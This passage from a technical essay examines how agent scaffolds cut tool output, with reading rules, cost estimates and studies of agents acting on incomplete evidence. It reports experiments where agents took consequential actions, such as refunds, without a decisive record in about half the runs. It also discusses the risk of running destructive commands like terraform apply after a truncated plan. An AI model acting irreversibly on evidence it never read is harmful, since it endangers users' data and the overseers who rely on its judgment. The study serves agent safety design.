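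Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested a rule that forces agents to read, though for question answering. The agents searched a collection of text, received short snippets and could open the full passages. If an agent tried to answer without opening any, the scaffold rejected the answer and prompted it to open one. With GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting, accuracy rose by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 percentage points on three sets of 1,000 questions. On the questions that the agent answered without reading when the rule was absent, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points.

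Roh and Han also tried telling the agent to read without enforcing it. This reduced how often the agent skipped reading, but did not improve its accuracy as the enforced rule had. More reasoning was not a reliable substitute for the rule. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to think for up to 1,024 tokens, it skipped reading more often on all three sets.

The rule did not help an agent that already read reliably. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini's accuracy stayed the same on one set and fell by 4 and 7 points on the others, each with only 100 questions. Only the 7-point loss was statistically significant, and all eight answers that changed from right to wrong on that set came from runs that had reached their step limit. When the task involves a destructive command, running out of steps is much better than wrongly running the command, because it leaves the database intact.

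*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tested a scaffold that made agents look inside a paper before they could search again or answer. Agents answered 133 of 540 questions correctly both with and without this rule, though they made 27% more searches inside papers with it.

The two results are compatible because forced reading helps when it leads the agent to the right text. On the two question sets where Roh and Han could check, 94% of the forced reads opened a passage that supported the answer. In the scientific test, the scaffold chose the highest-ranked unread paper, and agents looked inside the paper they needed on only 199 questions, compared with 191 without the rule. A rule for the Terraform plan should therefore require the agent to read the exact lines that the scaffold withheld. If any read satisfied the rule, the agent could reopen the first page and proceed.

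The scaffold also has to enforce the rule in code. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 11 coding agents in *Harness Engineering*. In OpenCode, the editing tool's description says that an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file, but the researchers found no code that tracks what the model has read.

Another agent in their study, Pi, does enforce a related rule. If the model's own message hits the length limit, Pi runs none of the tool calls in it, because an incomplete command can still look valid. If the model was writing `rm -rf /srv/app/cache` and the message broke off after `/srv/app`, the scaffold would have a working command that deletes the whole application.

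A scaffold that refuses a broken call also needs to keep the broken text out of the conversation. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, describes a scaffold whose most damaging defect was that it correctly refused broken calls but copied their text back into the conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's scaffold dropped the broken calls and let the next reply be longer, up to 20,000 tokens.

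Like Pi's rule, the proposed block stops an action when the scaffold detects incomplete text, but it applies to text the model reads rather than text the model writes. The block is harder to build because the scaffold has to identify irreversible commands. It could easily catch `terraform apply`, but perhaps not a script called `deploy.sh` that runs the same command.

The block also has to ensure that the agent applies the plan it read. If the agent runs `terraform apply` without naming a saved plan, Terraform makes a new one, which may differ. The losses on long inputs suggest that the model can still overlook line 620 after receiving it. Combining the block with the query for deletions would reduce that risk, because the scaffold could put the database's name at the top of its refusal.

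### Commands that are unsafe to repeat

Most recovery guidance works only if the missing text still exists or the agent can produce it again. But rerunning a billing script to see the middle of its output could charge every customer a second time. Some output also appears only once, such as a recovery key that a program displays when it creates an account.

Lencevicius measured how much this difference matters in synthetic episodes. In each episode, an agent saw a fact early on, did a series of routine steps, and then had to pick the one of ten options that matched it. In one condition the scaffold kept the full history, and in the other it dropped the oldest part, including the fact. In half of the episodes, the agent could look the fact up again.

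| Model and history | Correct, fact could be looked up | Correct, fact could not be looked up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, full history | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, oldest part dropped | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, full history | 198 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, oldest part dropped | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

Both models recovered perfectly when they could look the fact up, usually with a single request. Without that option, GPT-6 Luna's score fell to 7.5%, about chance. Telling it to carry useful information forward in its replies raised the score only to 28.5%, and a model can't carry forward text that was cut before reaching it.

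In all the episodes where the fact was permanently lost, including those where the agent had derived it, GPT-6 Luna chose an option in 387 of 400 and was right in 31, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose one. If the choice had been an irreversible action, declining would have been far safer than guessing. But both models could tell from the final question that they needed a particular fact, and an agent that has lost a warning may get no such signal.

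The safest remedy is to save the full output of every command before cutting any of it, because a scaffold can't reliably identify in advance which commands are safe to repeat. The truncation marker should give the path to the saved copy and advise against running the command again, since an agent that has learned to rerun tests to see their results may also rerun a database migration. The marker in zagens-cli gives the number of missing bytes but no path, and Claude Code gives no path when a command fails.

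Saving the output preserves the evidence but doesn't undo the command. Preventing the damage requires a preview that changes nothing, such as `terraform plan`, and a scaffold that shows the agent the important part of that preview.

### An illustrative rule for reading the rest

Whether the missing text is worth reading depends on the stakes. A simple rule is to read it when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that it holds a decisive warning, L is the loss if the agent misses that warning, and c is the cost of reading. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

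The 256-line cuts omit 1,144 lines of the plan, or 17,160 tokens at 15 tokens per line. At an assumed $5 per million input tokens, reading them once costs about $0.09. If missing a warning would cost $50,000, reading them is worthwhile even if the chance that they contain one is only 1 in 580,000.

That figure is too low, because the text stays in the conversation. If the agent makes 30 more calls and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the total rises to

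17,160 × (1 + 30 × 0.1) × $5 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.34.

Without caching, the cost would be $2.66. Removing the text later may not save money either. In Lencevicius's experiment, dropping old text reduced the number of tokens by 10% to 16% but made GPT-6 Luna's runs about three to four times as expensive, because the provider could reuse less of its earlier computation. Cutting text before it enters the conversation avoids this problem.

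Delay also costs money. If a person who costs $100 an hour waits 10 seconds for the reading to finish, that adds $0.28. The cost of distraction is harder to estimate and could be the largest. If the extra text lowered the chance of finishing a task worth $50 by two percentage points, the expected cost would be another $1.00. The total would then be about $1.62.

| Possible loss | Chance needed if reading costs $0.09 | Chance needed if it costs $1.62 |
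|---|---|---|
| $5, repeating a test run | 1.7% | 32% |
| $500, rebuilding a test database | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 310 |
| $50,000, losing production data | 1 in 580,000 | 1 in 31,000 |

The rule also assumes that reading prevents the loss. If the agent notices and heeds only half the warnings it receives, the chances in the table have to double. The case for reading is still strong before an action that could destroy production data.

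Nobody has measured p for tool output, and the agent can't estimate it from the lines it sees. This hardly matters for the most dangerous actions, because any plausible value of p is above the threshold. The threshold for a routine test log is high enough that leaving the middle unread is usually reasonable.

The loss also depends on what the agent does next. A plan that nobody applies can't harm a database, so L is close to zero when the output arrives and rises sharply when the agent requests `terraform apply`. This favours returning a short result first and blocking the agent when it makes that request, so that the scaffold supplies the full text only when the stakes justify it.

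Before reading everything, the agent could run the query for deletions. One more call in a conversation of 40,000 cached tokens costs about $0.02 at the same prices. If the results include the database, the agent has a reason to stop. If the query returns nothing, p falls to the chance of some other harmful change, and the agent can apply the rule again with the lower p.

### No documented case of harm

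No published incident or experiment appears to show harm resulting from a scaffold cutting a warning out of a tool result. In the nearest experiment, another part of their study, Lin and colleagues took 43 tasks in which one action was justified and made one decisive record unavailable, such as proof that a customer was eligible for a refund. Three combinations of model and scaffold still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs.

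In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted, it had queried the tool that should have returned the missing record, though this doesn't show that the agent noticed the record was missing. A system message stating that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect on how often the agents acted, but with 43 tasks per combination, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The agents held back much more often when the requester claimed that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory, acting in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 tasks. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, which would be a reason to make truncation markers specific about what is missing.

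In this experiment, the agents lacked proof that they should act, so a careful agent could notice that something was missing. When a scaffold cuts a warning, by contrast, the remaining output may look like complete permission to continue. Lin and colleagues also altered a record in 22 of the tasks so that it visibly ruled the action out, and the rate of acting fell by 55 to 70 percentage points. Those agents often did respond to contrary evidence that they could retrieve. Nobody has compared how agents act when a scaffold delivers a warning with how they act when it cuts the same warning.

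The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none happen, because ordinary records would seldom reveal one. With shortened logs like those in *Harness or Model?*, an investigator could see that an agent deleted a database after reading a plan, but not whether the plan's warning had reached the agent.
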